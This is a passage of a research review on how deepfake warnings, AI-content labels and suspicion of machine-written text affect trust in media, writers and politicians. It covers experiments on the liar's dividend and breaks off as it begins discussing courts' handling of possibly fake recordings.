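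When a feed labels fakes, it is sensible to trust its unlabelled items somewhat more. Suppose 10% of the images in a feed are fake and labels catch 80% of them. Of 1,000 images, 80 carry a label, and 20 of the remaining 920 are fake. An unlabelled image then has about a 2% chance of being fake, compared with 10% if the feed had no labels. If labels catch only 20% of the fakes, about 8% of the unlabelled images are fake, and the same extra trust would be a mistake. Malicious fakes are the least likely to be labelled, because the people who make them have every reason to leave labels off.

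Labels can also lower belief in content that is accurate. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment on a random sample of British adults. The half who saw a text labeled as AI-generated found it less accurate than the others did, but the label had limited effects beyond that text. Earlier experiments had conflicting results, and most used volunteers from online panels, whose reactions may differ from other people's. A label's wording also matters. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports that people understood "AI generated" as describing how an image was made, but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone wanted to mislead them.

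A platform could avoid the implied truth effect by labelling everything. Tenhundfeld and colleagues showed 204 people, mostly students, about fifty short clips of Joe Biden, each truthfully labelled "actual video" or "deepfake". Participants later read a list of the statements and tried to remember which were real. They remembered 15.8% of the genuine statements as deepfakes and 6.2% of the deepfakes as genuine. The labels worked well (d′ was about 2.5), but participants leaned towards answering "deepfake" (c was −0.27).

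The students may have relied partly on plausibility, because some of the invented statements were outlandish, such as Biden favouring a more politically correct name for the White House. The study had no unlabelled group for comparison, so the labels may not have caused the lean towards doubt. But a platform that labels genuine and fake videos accurately could still leave people doubting real statements more often than they believe invented ones.

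In Erscoi and Kinnunen's experiment, a "verified source" label did not reliably affect accuracy, but listeners spent about half a minute less on the clips that carried it and more often deleted marks they had already made.

### Why surveys of trust cannot settle it

*Striking the balance between fake and real* notes that surveys have shown low trust in news together with high concern about misinformation, and van der Meer and colleagues write that trust in the media has been falling in most countries. Deepfakes may not be the cause, since researchers were already describing a worldwide decline in trust in news by 2018. In the British experiment of 2020, only 4.1% of participants had seen the Obama video before, even though it had drawn millions of views.

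Several other things changed over the same period, including political attacks on the press and how much news people get through social media. Distrust may also come first, if people who already suspect the media pay more attention to stories about fakery. And fakes have become more common and more convincing, so a person who trusts recordings less than in 2018 may be responding reasonably to that change and not to a warning. A survey question such as "How much do you trust the news?" cannot separate these explanations. It also doesn't measure belief in recordings, since someone can distrust journalists' choice of stories and still believe that a video of a flood is real.

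The experiments help estimate how much of a decline in trust could come from awareness of deepfakes. If 40% of a country trusted the news and everyone there experienced the same effect as the German newspaper readers, a fall of 0.1 standard deviations, the share would drop to about 36%. A larger fall would need other causes or many warnings whose effects add up, a possibility no experiment has tested.

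The Government Office for Science's *Deepfakes and media literacy* (2025), which records a meeting of British experts in March 2024, nonetheless states that awareness of deepfakes can cause confusion, uncertainty and a lack of trust in institutions. One of the two studies it cites for this is the British experiment whose effect on trust was about 0.015 points. However, the experts saw no clear evidence that deepfakes or other misinformation had significant effects on how people vote.

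### How large the effect is, and for whom

The table gives the main results in standard deviations of people's answers. The figures for van der Meer and colleagues and for Tulin and colleagues are converted from the published results.

| Experiment | What people saw first | What they judged | Rise in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ternovski and colleagues, fictional politician | Warning directly above the clip | That clip, genuine | 0.5 |
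| Ternovski and colleagues, Romney | Warning directly above the clip | That clip, genuine | 0.2 |
| Van der Meer and colleagues | Article about misinformation | True headlines | at least about 0.17 |
| Campante and colleagues | Game of spotting AI pictures | News in general | 0.1 |
| Tulin and colleagues | Video about AI disinformation | Genuine and fake news items | about 0.08 |

Warnings about deepfakes make people doubt a genuine recording most when the warning is attached to that recording, and less when it is about something else. This may be because people mostly read the warning as a comment on the specific clip, and it changes their view of recordings in general only a little. This explanation is a guess, because the experiments differ in many other ways. Researchers should test it by giving different groups the same warning and varying how closely it is tied to the clip.

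The effect may also be short-lived. Tulin and colleagues cite an experiment that tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Most of these measures made Americans and Poles more sceptical of true statements as well as false ones, but had no significant effect in Hong Kong. In a follow-up with the Americans a week later, both effects had disappeared. General trust in institutions had hardly changed even at the start.

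*Striking the balance between fake and real* reports that warnings had no overall effect on how well people told true news from false, but that their side effect on belief in accurate news depended on how much people already trusted the media. Ternovski and colleagues found some evidence that people distrusted political videos more before the 2020 election than after it. On present evidence, a single warning makes perhaps one person in ten doubt a genuine clip seen immediately afterwards, and fewer than one in twenty doubt news in another form.

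An experiment could settle whether the effect is general if it used recordings of voices as well as video. It would give participants a real news report about deepfakes instead of a sentence above a clip, then wait a day or a week before playing them genuine and fake recordings. Half would judge whether each recording was real. The other half would hear the recordings as ordinary voicemails or news clips and decide what to do about them, without being prompted to think of fakes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false alarm rate from 32% to 36%, researchers would need about 2,200 independent judgments of genuine recordings in each group. Erscoi and Kinnunen's two groups together supplied 235. Testing whether years of headlines have a larger effect than one report would take longer. Researchers could, for example, randomly assign some people to receive regular stories about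 deepfakes over several months and test both groups during that time.

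## How suspicion of machine writing changes trust in writers

An employer who wrongly decides that a chatbot wrote a cover letter may think the applicant lazy or dishonest and not hire them. This is a false belief about a person, whereas wrongly doubting a video usually leads to a false belief about an event. Readers make such judgments about writers even though most of them are right only slightly more often than chance. The writer may never hear of the suspicion and would find it hard to disprove.

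AI help improves readers' impressions of a writer when they don't suspect it. For *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political issues and then to edit a chatbot's version of the same opinion. About 10,000 other people, who didn't know how the paragraphs were written, rated the AI-assisted ones clearer and much more informative. The odds that they took the writer for a native English speaker were about four times as high for AI-assisted paragraphs, and a separate group of readers trusted AI-assisted writers more. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2021) reports a similar contrast for smart replies, the short answers that a messaging app suggests. People viewed the AI negatively, but its use improved how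 they saw each other. Distrust of writers who use AI therefore seems to come mostly from the belief that they used it, not from how their prose reads.

### Suspicion without any machine text

In *AI-Mediated Communication* (2019), Jakesch, French and colleagues separated the effect of suspecting machine writing from the effect of the text itself by using only profiles that real Airbnb hosts had written. Participants rated from 0 to 100 whether each host would keep a clean and safe home, care about guests' needs and deal honestly with them.

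In the first experiment, 389 people rated ten profiles. Half believed the hosts had written all of them. The others watched a short video of an invented AI system composing a profile and believed it had written all ten. The average rating was 66.6 in both groups.

In the second experiment, the researchers told about 200 new participants that AI had written some of the profiles and hosts had written the rest, without saying which. Participants also rated each profile on a six-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely AI-generated". For each step towards "AI-generated", trust was about 2.5 points lower among hosts whom earlier raters had found trustworthy, but only about 0.8 points lower among hosts with poor earlier ratings, whose scores had less room to fall. This pattern alone does not show that suspicion lowers trust, because people who dislike a host may also be more likely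 to suspect that AI wrote the profile.

The third experiment tested cause and effect. The researchers chose 15 profiles that other people had found typical of AI and 15 that had seemed human. They randomly assigned 208 people to four groups and gave each group different information about the same profiles. The table gives the average trust ratings, some calculated from the published regression.

| What participants believed or did | Human-seeming profiles | AI-seeming profiles | Difference |
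|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts wrote everything | 69.3 | 71.1 | +1.8 |
| Mixed sources, no labels | 71.5 | 70.3 | −1.3 |
| Mixed sources, each profile labelled | 71.3 | 68.7 | −2.5 |
| Mixed sources, participants first guessed the author | 69.4 | 66.2 | −3.2 |

Believing in a mixture lowered the scores of the AI-seeming profiles by 3.1 to 5.0 points relative to the others, a modest effect of at most about 0.3 standard deviations. The group averages are each uncertain by several points, so the change in the difference between the two kinds of profile is more reliable than any single figure in the table.

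In the group that guessed first, participants who were sure a machine had written a profile rated its host 61.7, and those who were sure a human had written it rated the host 78.3. Suspicion alone probably doesn't explain this gap of almost 17 points, because labels identifying the supposedly machine-written profiles changed the comparison by only 4.4 points. Much of the gap may come from people who disliked a host first and then concluded that a machine had written the profile.

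Participants complained that AI profiles lacked emotion and authenticity, but rarely that they were inaccurate. Some resented the host for taking a shortcut, and one wondered "what else they'll be lazy about". This could explain why AI profiles did no harm when every host used the same system. In that case, a guest learns nothing about a particular host from the use of AI, but when other hosts write their own profiles, using it looks like a choice. The experiments did not test whether guests would refuse to book.

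### Admitting to AI use

Writers who disclose their AI use to prevent suspicion can lose trust as a result. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona. Students' trust fell by 16% when they learned that a professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Trust fell even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had checked it.

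In a later experiment, Schilke and Reimann (*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, 2026) asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half learned that he had drafted it with ChatGPT. They gave him an average trust rating of 2.38, compared with 2.81 from the rest, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. With so few participants, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.9 standard deviations. Those who learned about ChatGPT also saw him as less authentic and less committed to his job, and his way of working as less typical. People expect personal effort in a dismissal letter, so the loss of trust may be smaller for a routine notice.

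Disclosing AI use does not always reduce trust. In a separate study, Schilke and Reimann asked 130 people about a manager who said she used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants, and 54 had no concerns about whether this was socially appropriate. People who view AI favourably penalise disclosure less, according to *LLM or Human?*, though Ober reports that even frequent AI users trusted the discloser less. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) compared news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure and a detailed one, and found that trust fell only with the detailed one.

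Schilke and Reimann found the largest loss of trust when someone else exposed a person's use of AI. Whether hiding AI use preserves more trust than admitting it therefore depends on the risk of exposure. Suppose that admitting to AI use lowers a reader's trust by 18% and exposure lowers it by 30% (an invented figure). A writer who cared only about trust would then stay silent unless the chance of exposure was above 60%. Most readers cannot recognise AI text reliably, so the chance will often be much lower. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) notes that some writers hide their AI use because they fear that others will devalue their work. Honest writers then lose trust that writers who go undetected keep, and readers who discover hidden AI use have a reason to suspect other writers.

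### Whether the text or the writer loses

Suspicion and disclosure lower opinions of the writer more consistently than opinions of the text. In an experiment by Rae, described in *LLM or Human?*, readers trusted the quality of a text equally whether or not a label said its creator had used AI, but they thought the labelled creators were less qualified and less hard-working. Readers can check a text for themselves but have to guess how much effort or skill went into it.

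But an AI label sometimes lowers readers' opinion of the text itself. In the experiment on a random sample of British adults, the label made people think a text less accurate. *LLM or Human?* also cites a study by Zhang and Gosline in which people rated AI-generated advertisements higher than human ones, but by a smaller margin once they knew the source. The effect of a label probably depends on the kind of text and on what readers are asked to rate.

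Readers who suspect that an unlabeled text is AI-written tend to rate both the writer and the writing much lower. In three experiments reported in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) showed 940 Americans profiles of invented freelance marketing writers, each with a press release. Participants who did not suspect AI rated their likelihood of hiring the freelancer between 70 and 80 out of 100. Those who strongly suspected it rated theirs at about 40, and they also rated the writing much lower. As in the second host-profile experiment, suspicion may not have caused the low ratings, since a reader may find a press release poor and then decide that a machine wrote it.

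### Who bears false suspicion

Humans wrote every press release in those experiments. To provoke suspicion, the researchers edited half of them, making three sentences wordier and swapping common words for rarer ones, so that "friendly villagers" became "affable villagers". They also varied the freelancers' names and photographs to suggest different genders, races or nationalities. The table shows how often participants thought a freelancer had used AI.

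| Experiment | White men | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 42.2% | White women, 35.3% |
| Race | 40.2% | Black men, 37.2% |
| Nationality | 35.1% | East Asian men, 42.0% |

Participants suspected men more than women, mainly when the press release had the wordier style. Suspicion did not differ significantly by race. It differed significantly by nationality in a simple comparison, but not once the researchers accounted for writing style.

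The white men were named Brett Larsen and Graham Meyer in all three experiments, yet the share of participants who suspected them of using AI ranged from 35.1% to 42.2%. That seven-point spread is as large as the gaps between groups, so the evidence that any group attracts more suspicion is weak. Kadoma and colleagues also found no significant group differences in ratings of quality or willingness to hire, so false suspicion appeared to harm everyone about equally.

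This is only indirect evidence about people who write in a second language. An East Asian name may lead some readers to assume that the writer needed help with English, but the press releases were in the same polished English whatever name was on them. Real second-language prose may attract suspicion for other reasons. Readers of online profiles wrongly took grammatical errors as a sign of a machine, and one Amazon reviewer blamed a book's faults on AI, poor editing or an author whose first language was not English. Writers who fear that reaction can use a chatbot to remove the errors. Röttger and colleagues' results suggest that readers will then be more likely to take them for native speakers. However, the writers face the usual penalty if they admit using the chatbot.

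Suspicion puts students at risk because their readers have power over them. The German lecturers in Ramos's review mistook 36% of human-written thesis excerpts for machine text. This figure does not show how often universities accuse honest students, because the lecturers knew they were looking for machine text and not every suspicion leads to a formal accusation. It also does not show whether second-language students are suspected disproportionately often. The experiments with freelancers suggest that a formal style and an unusual vocabulary would put a student at risk, whatever their background.

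### Accusations in Amazon reviews

Book reviews show how often readers voice suspicion of AI without being asked to look for it. For *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, independent researcher Victor Dibia collected 1,577 reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories in early 2026. He used a language model to find reviews claiming that AI had written a book, and checked every one it flagged. His analysis covers the 863 reviews that gave one to three stars.

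The model flagged 38 of these reviews, or 4.4%. The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI, but all 13 of those accusations concerned three titles. In the other categories, the rate ranged from 0.8% for American history to 5.7% for gardening. Dibia deliberately collected extra one-star reviews and took those that Amazon ranked as most helpful, so the figures describe prominent criticism, not the opinions of all readers.

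Two of the 38 reviews turned out not to mention AI at all. The table shows the main evidence that the other 36 offered.

| Main evidence | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Style of the prose | 8 |
| None | 7 |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| Poor writing or editing | 4 |
| Visible AI output, such as generated pictures | 4 |
| An author who seemed not to exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| Style unlike the author's earlier work | 1 |

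Seven of the 36 reviews go beyond complaints about quality or style, citing generated pictures, other visible output or an author who seemed not to exist. Many of the others may use "AI-generated" simply as an insult for dull or careless writing. The book's subject also influenced how readers explained its faults. Among reviews that strongly complained of shallow content, 13.0% of those for books about AI also blamed AI, compared with 4.4% of those for books about gardening, history or self-help.

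Dibia could not check whether the accusations were true, because nobody knows which of the books contain machine text and detectors can miss it. At least two were false, since they were made against books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. His published rates imply that these were the only accusations among 223 critical reviews of books published before 2023, or about 0.9%, compared with about 5.3% of the 640 reviews of newer books. The 0.9% is a rough minimum for the rate of false accusations, and is probably too low because some reviews of the older books also predate ChatGPT and could not have mentioned it. The higher rate for newer books may reflect real machine text, but it may also come from their subjects and publishers. Self-published books attracted more suspicion and probably contain more machine text.

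Agreement between reviewers is a better sign of machine writing than a single accusation, especially when they cite concrete evidence. Eight books drew at least two accusations, and for four of these a reviewer cited evidence such as an untraceable author. The accusations did not visibly hurt the books. Accused titles ranked as high on the bestseller lists as the others, and the most accused one, *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, still had an average of 4.1 stars. But Dibia sampled only bestsellers, which excluded any book that suspicion had kept off the lists.

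### Writing under the threat of detection

Suspicion may also change how people write. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, asked 21 people to write short opinion pieces for and against remote work, with a chatbot available, and warned 12 of them that an AI detection tool would analyse their texts. Then 251 judges read pairs of texts, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and picked the one "written by a human". They chose the warned writer's text in 54.13% of 1,999 comparisons.

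Tabach found no clear differences between warned and unwarned writers in vocabulary, sentence length or use of "I". Most writers in both groups pasted in at least one of the chatbot's answers almost word for word. Warned writers spent longer on the task, though, and some of them stopped using the chatbot altogether, which no unwarned writer did.

The result depends heavily on who was in each group. Tabach treated the 1,999 comparisons as independent, but they all concerned the same 41 texts by 21 people, most of them from his own social circle. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges chose that person's two texts as human 72% and 76% of the time. Without those texts, the warned group's share falls to 52.1%, no longer significantly different from chance (p ≈ 0.07) even if every comparison counts as independent. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a warning makes writing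 seem more human. Judges also picked the other text as the human one in about a quarter of the comparisons involving the person who wrote without AI, which shows how hard it is for an honest writer to escape suspicion.

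## Whether falsely calling evidence fake protects the accused

Readers trust honest writers less when they suspect them of using a machine. Similar suspicion about a genuine recording may help the person it incriminates. Chesney and Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend. To test whether it exists, researchers have compared falsely calling evidence fake with staying silent, apologizing or simply denying the accusation, mostly using American politicians and written reports.

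### Two ways a false denial can work

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) summarise the first experiments on the question, which they ran themselves, in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*. They distinguish two strategies, and politicians have used both without needing deepfakes to exist. The first is to point out that fakes are everywhere, so that even people who want the truth no longer know what to believe. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen fake photos from 2012 and that people should be patient. The second is to blame opponents and give supporters a reason to rally round. In the same year Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called tapes of him insulting women and Black people "phony", although experts had confirmed them, and accused his enemies of trying to hijack a Martin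 Luther King Day ceremony.

The uncertainty route can work even on people who reason well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as an inference in which people find a denial more credible when they think fakes are more common. Suppose people think that 5% of damaging recordings are fake (an invented figure), that everyone incriminated by a fake denies it, and that half of those incriminated by a genuine recording do too. Out of 1,000 recordings, 50 honest people and 475 liars would issue denials, so a denial has about a 10% chance of being true. If people think that 20% of recordings are fake, the chance rises to a third. But if every guilty person denies the recording, a denial carries no information, and its chance of being true is just the share of recordings people already thought were fake, 5% or 20%. The dividend should therefore grow as fakes seem more common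 and shrink as more guilty people claim that genuine recordings are fake.

The rallying route doesn't depend on such reasoning. A loyal supporter may suspect the recording is genuine and still welcome a reason to defend the politician. If the two routes work separately, the first should lower belief in the scandal and mainly affect people without strong party ties, while rallying should mainly affect the politician's own side.

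### Denials of written reports

Schiff and colleagues ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made offensive remarks, mostly about race or gender. All four had left politics, so the experiments could not affect an election. Some participants read a transcript and others watched the video with the news channel's banner cropped out. The researchers wrote the politicians' responses themselves.

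| Experiment | Date | Participants | Form of the story | Responses compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2021 | 2,503 | Text or video | Silence, both kinds of denial |
| 2 | April 2021 | 2,518 | Text | Silence, both kinds of denial, denial followed by a fact-check |
| 3 | October 2021 | 2,996 | Text | Apology, simple denial, denial citing misinformation |
| 4 | November 2022 | 4,432 | Text or video | Silence, both kinds of denial |
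| 5 | November 2022 | 2,838 | Text | Silence, both kinds of denial |

Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that they would support the politician, defend him against critics, vote for him and donate to him. The researchers combined the four answers into one score. The next table shows, in standard deviations, how much a false denial raised that score compared with silence.

| | Denial stressing uncertainty | Denial blaming opponents |
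|---|---|---|
| Text, February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Text, November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Text, four experiments combined | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | no significant gain | no significant gain |
| Video, November 2022 | no significant gain | 0.14 |

Both kinds of denial helped politicians accused in written reports. In the first experiment, 44% of those who read the transcript without a response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a denial.

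Most people who stopped opposing the politician after a denial became neutral rather than supportive. *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”* reports that, among people in the fourth experiment who belonged to neither party, opposition fell from 58% to 46% or 47%, depending on the denial, but support rose only from 11% to 13% or 14%. That may be enough for a politician who needs a scandal to fade, but it would win few new votes.

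Blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among people from the politician's own party and, unexpectedly, by 0.17 among people from the other party. Also unexpectedly, stressing uncertainty worked no better on independents than on the politician's own party.

These gains may have little to do with deepfakes or fake news. In the third experiment, a politician who cited misinformation did 0.10 standard deviations better than one who apologised. One who denied the story without mentioning misinformation did about 0.04 better, which was not statistically significant. The gap between the two denials was 0.06, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to about 0.15. Liars could always deny a true story, and the experiment does not show that they now do better by also citing misinformation. Schiff and colleagues point out that a simple denial may also be more credible than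 it used to be, but there are no similar experiments from before 2017 to test this.

The text versions may also have been unusually easy to deny. They were transcripts that didn't name a newspaper or channel, so readers had little to weigh against the politician's denial. Readers might believe a newspaper they trust over the politician.

### Denials of video

Video was much harder to deny than text. In the first experiment, neither strategy raised support when the evidence was video, and both worked significantly better against text. In the fourth experiment, 21 months later, blaming opponents did work against video. That was the only success in four attempts, but because it came in the later experiment, video may be becoming easier to deny.

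The supplement also reports the fourth experiment using a score that leaves out donations, which few people were willing to make. On that score, the two denials together raised support by 0.11 standard deviations when the evidence was a video, which was significant, and by 0.23 when it was text. By late 2022, calling a video a deepfake seems to have worked about half as well as denying a written report.

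Schiff and colleagues suggest several reasons for the change. In the first experiment, 22% of participants had never heard of software that fabricates video, compared with 8% in the fourth. The fourth also took place just after the 2022 elections, when party feeling was high, which would help a denial that blames opponents. Its participants came from a different survey company and were far more attentive, with 96% passing both attention checks, compared with 44% in the first.

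The politician called the text story false but called the video a deepfake, which is a less likely claim because somebody would have had to go to the trouble of making one. Part of the gap between text and video may come from this difference in the denials and not from any special trust in video.

### Belief in the scandal and trust in the media

Denials raised support for the politician more reliably than they lowered belief in the story. In three of the four experiments that compared denial with silence, participants who read a denial believed the story as much as those who read no response. However, the researchers had asked whether participants believed "the story about the politician", which some may have taken to mean the politician's own version. In the fifth experiment, the researchers instead quoted the remark and asked whether the politician had really made it. Of those who read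 no response, 44% said yes, compared with 36% and 35% in the two groups that read a denial.

In the second experiment, people who said they believed the denial were no less likely than others to believe the original story, although the two contradict each other. They were more likely to say the denial had affected their support (42%, compared with 8%). Some may have answered as loyal supporters, and others may not have held firm beliefs about a politician who had left office years before. Either way, a denial can help a politician without convincing anyone that the evidence is fake. Voters may reward a politician who seems to fight back, or who shares their dislike of the press.

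In four experiments by Schiff and colleagues, false denials did not change trust in the media compared with silence, though the researchers had expected them to reduce it. Only 23% to 33% of those who read no denial said they trusted the media, which left limited room for a fall. In the third experiment, trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a denial citing misinformation than after an apology, but this may be because a politician's apology confirms that the reporters were right.

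### A larger gain in Germany

A smaller experiment, reported in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, seems to contradict the results on video. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel tested 182 people in Germany, most of them students. Each watched a genuine clip of an American politician slurring their words, either Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, or Robin Comey, a Democratic state representative in Connecticut. The researchers asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

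Participants rated the politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7, then judged the video on a scale from 1 ("not technically manipulated") to 7 ("technically manipulated"), where 4 meant "undecided". The table shows the averages.

| | Phelan | Comey |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership, after deepfake claim | 4.39 | 4.07 |
| Leadership, after apology | 2.97 | 3.01 |
| Video seems manipulated, after deepfake claim | 5.21 | 4.12 |
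| Video seems manipulated, after apology | 4.09 | 3.32 |

Claiming that the video was a deepfake raised the leadership score by an average of 1.22 points, about one standard deviation. Trust in the media did not differ between the groups, though people who thought the video was manipulated trusted the media slightly less.

The two sets of experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they compare the false denial with different things. Schiff and colleagues compared denying a video with staying silent. Grohmann and colleagues had no silent group, so the 1.22 points combine any gain from lying with any loss from confessing. Apologising for giving a speech while drunk confirms the accusation, and being drunk at work bears directly on competence, which the leadership scale measures. The German experiment is good evidence that a politician in this position does better to lie than to confess,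 but it doesn't show that lying works better than saying nothing.

The participants' judgments of the video are consistent with this. The deepfake claim raised their manipulation rating by 0.94 points, and each extra point was associated with a leadership rating 0.22 points higher. Multiplying the two suggests that disbelief in the video accounted for about 0.20 points, or a sixth, of the 1.22-point difference. This estimate is uncertain because the researchers did not randomly assign people to disbelieve the video. Someone who thought the politician seemed capable may have concluded that the video must be fake.

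Viewers were doubtful even after reading Phelan's apology, which admitted the fault, and rated the video "undecided" on average. The definition of deepfakes they had just read may have made them suspicious, and some may have thought the clip had been slowed down, which makes speech sound slurred. A video of slurred speech is also easier to explain away than one in which a politician plainly makes an offensive remark.

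Grohmann and colleagues emphasise familiarity, because people are more likely to believe what they have seen before. Participants in Schiff and colleagues' experiments found half of the videos somewhat familiar, whereas the German participants knew neither the politicians nor the clips, so they had no earlier impression for the denial to overcome. They also had no party loyalty to either politician and could not vote for them. The gain from denial may therefore be largest when a recording first appears. Testing this would mean showing both groups the same video and comparing silence, apology and denial, which nobody seems to have done.

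### Fact-checks, true and false

In their second experiment, Schiff and colleagues tested whether a correction cancels the support a politician gains from a denial. One group read the denial and then a statement from a non-partisan fact-checking organisation confirming that he had made the remarks. The denial alone raised support by 0.077 standard deviations. With the fact-check, the change was −0.012, effectively zero.

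This evidence is encouraging but weak. The gain that the fact-check removed was the smallest of the eight gains against text, and the only one not clearly significant, so there was little to remove. The fact-check also came straight after the denial, with no reply from the accused. In politics, the accused can answer the fact-checkers, and many voters will never read the fact-check. Fewer than 2% of participants followed the links about spotting false news that the researchers offered at the end. The researchers did not test a fact-check against a denial that blames opponents, or against a denial of video.

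A false claim that evidence is fake can also be presented as a fact-check. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 Dutch adults a genuine video in which the EU politician Frans Timmermans argued for action on climate change. Some then read a fabricated fact-check, which said either that his claims were inaccurate or that the "climate lobby" had faked the video with AI. Both versions reduced the video's credibility by a similar amount. In a pretest with 108 people, credibility fell from 4.37 to 3.84 and 3.78 on a seven-point scale.

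The deepfake accusation did this damage even though readers found it less credible than the accusation of inaccuracy. Evidently, an accusation can make people doubt evidence even when they only half believe it, which fits Levine's idea of a trigger for suspicion. The effect lasted at least three days, and a false fact-check that arrived three days after the video also worked. Support for the climate policy did not change.

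In this experiment the attack came from a supposed third party instead of the person in the video. Third parties do this in politics too. Hameleers and Marquart describe an authentic video of Vladimir Putin from March 2022 that supporters of Ukraine dismissed as a deepfake because his hand seemed to pass through a microphone. The false claim served Putin's enemies, who wanted to show that he had not really appeared.

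Signed recordings would let the public check authenticity without relying on fact-checkers. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, people gain nothing by falsely calling a signed recording fake, but they gain more than before by falsely calling an unsigned one fake. If 5% of recordings are fake and 60% of the genuine ones carry a signature that forgers cannot copy, then 50 of the 430 unsigned recordings in every thousand are fake. That raises the chance that an unsigned recording is fake from 5% to about 12%. Pfefferkorn's worry about ordinary phone recordings in court therefore applies to politics too.

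Any remedy that makes people discount denials also affects innocent people. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found in an experiment with 2,085 people that fake videos of a scandal badly damaged an innocent politician, whereas fake text did not. People's trust in video thus makes it hard for innocent politicians to clear their names, as well as for guilty ones to escape blame. Fact-checks reduced the damage in Dan's experiment. But Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes newer research in which fact-checks did not undo all the damage, so an honest denial may not fully protect the accused either.

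### Denials of leaked audio

All of these experiments used text or video, and none seems to have tested a false denial of an audio recording, although politicians now often face leaked phone calls. Schiff and colleagues name whether such denials work as an open question. Audio is probably easier to deny than video, because cloned voices can already pass for the originals and a phone call has no face or setting to check.

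The best-documented case comes from Sudan. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, describes a leaked conversation in which the politician Mubarak Ardol and two others made contentious remarks about the 2018 revolution. In July 2023 Ardol published a statement claiming that AI had generated the recording. He argued both that anyone's voice, even a dead person's, is now easy to imitate and that his opponents had made the fake. Investigations showed that the recording was authentic.

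Of the 105 most-liked comments that Mohamed analysed, 91.4% expressed distrust of Ardol's denial and 1.9% accepted it. The most common reason for distrust (35.2%) was that AI could not have made such a recording, which had overlapping voices, private jokes and local slang. One commenter also noticed a satellite navigation system in the background. Others demanded that he take responsibility for his words (23.4%) or said that they had never trusted him (16.4%).

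Commenters are a poor sample of the public, because people who are angry with a politician are more likely to reply, and likes favour the popular view. The case also doesn't show how Ardol would have fared if he had stayed silent. Commenters were right that software in 2023 would have struggled to fake a lively conversation between three people, but a forger in 2026 could do much better, so the same denial would now be harder to dismiss on technical grounds.

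Mohamed also analysed 106 comments on a post that shared a fake recording of Sudan's army chief, and 82.1% expressed distrust of the post. Only 10.3% of the reasons given mentioned AI, while 37% concerned the person who had posted it. Commenters mostly judged correctly in both cases, but often because they disliked the speaker. This supports the view that people judge recordings largely by their source. It also suggests that a false denial would work much better from someone the audience already trusts.

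In Zimbabwe, prominent people caught on leaked recordings blame voice cloning "almost without exception", according to the opinion column *Has AI now created a world of fake or unreliable evidence?* (Mbofana, 2026). The column doesn't establish which recordings were genuine, so it is evidence that the excuse is common but not that it works. The calculation above suggests that the excuse should lose value if nearly everyone uses it.

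Known cases may also make false denials look less effective than they are. A denial counts as false only once someone has proved the recording genuine, and by then the denial has usually failed. Successful false denials remain among the disputed cases. One disputed recording, about an alleged payment of 500 crore (five billion) rupees to the activist Manoj Jarange, circulated in the Indian state of Maharashtra in October 2026. Jarange denies taking any money. *Maharashtra Politics Erupts Over Manoj Jarange's ₹500 Crore Audio Clip* (Mhamunkar, 2026) reports that one politician called the recording a conspiracy to defame the party Shiv Sena and another said that AI had generated it. Jarange insists that it is real and wants an investigation, according to Mid-Day's *Manoj Jarange says audio clip is genuine* (2026). Nobody had verified the clip when these reports appeared.

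While experts examine a recording, the people it implicates can keep saying that nothing has been proved, and the public may lose interest before the experts reach an answer. A denial can therefore help the accused even if it persuades no one. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) makes the same point about denials before the International Criminal Court.

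## How mock jurors and courts treat recordings that might be fake

A politician's claim that a recording is fake may never be settled, but a court has to decide how to treat a disputed recording before it can reach a verdict. In an American jury trial, the judge decides whether the jurors may hear it, and the jurors then decide whether to believe it.

### How a recording gets into evidence

Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever offers a recording must authenticate it by presenting enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what they claim. A judge who doubts the recording will usually still admit it if the evidence meets this standard. The other side can then challenge it in front of the jury.

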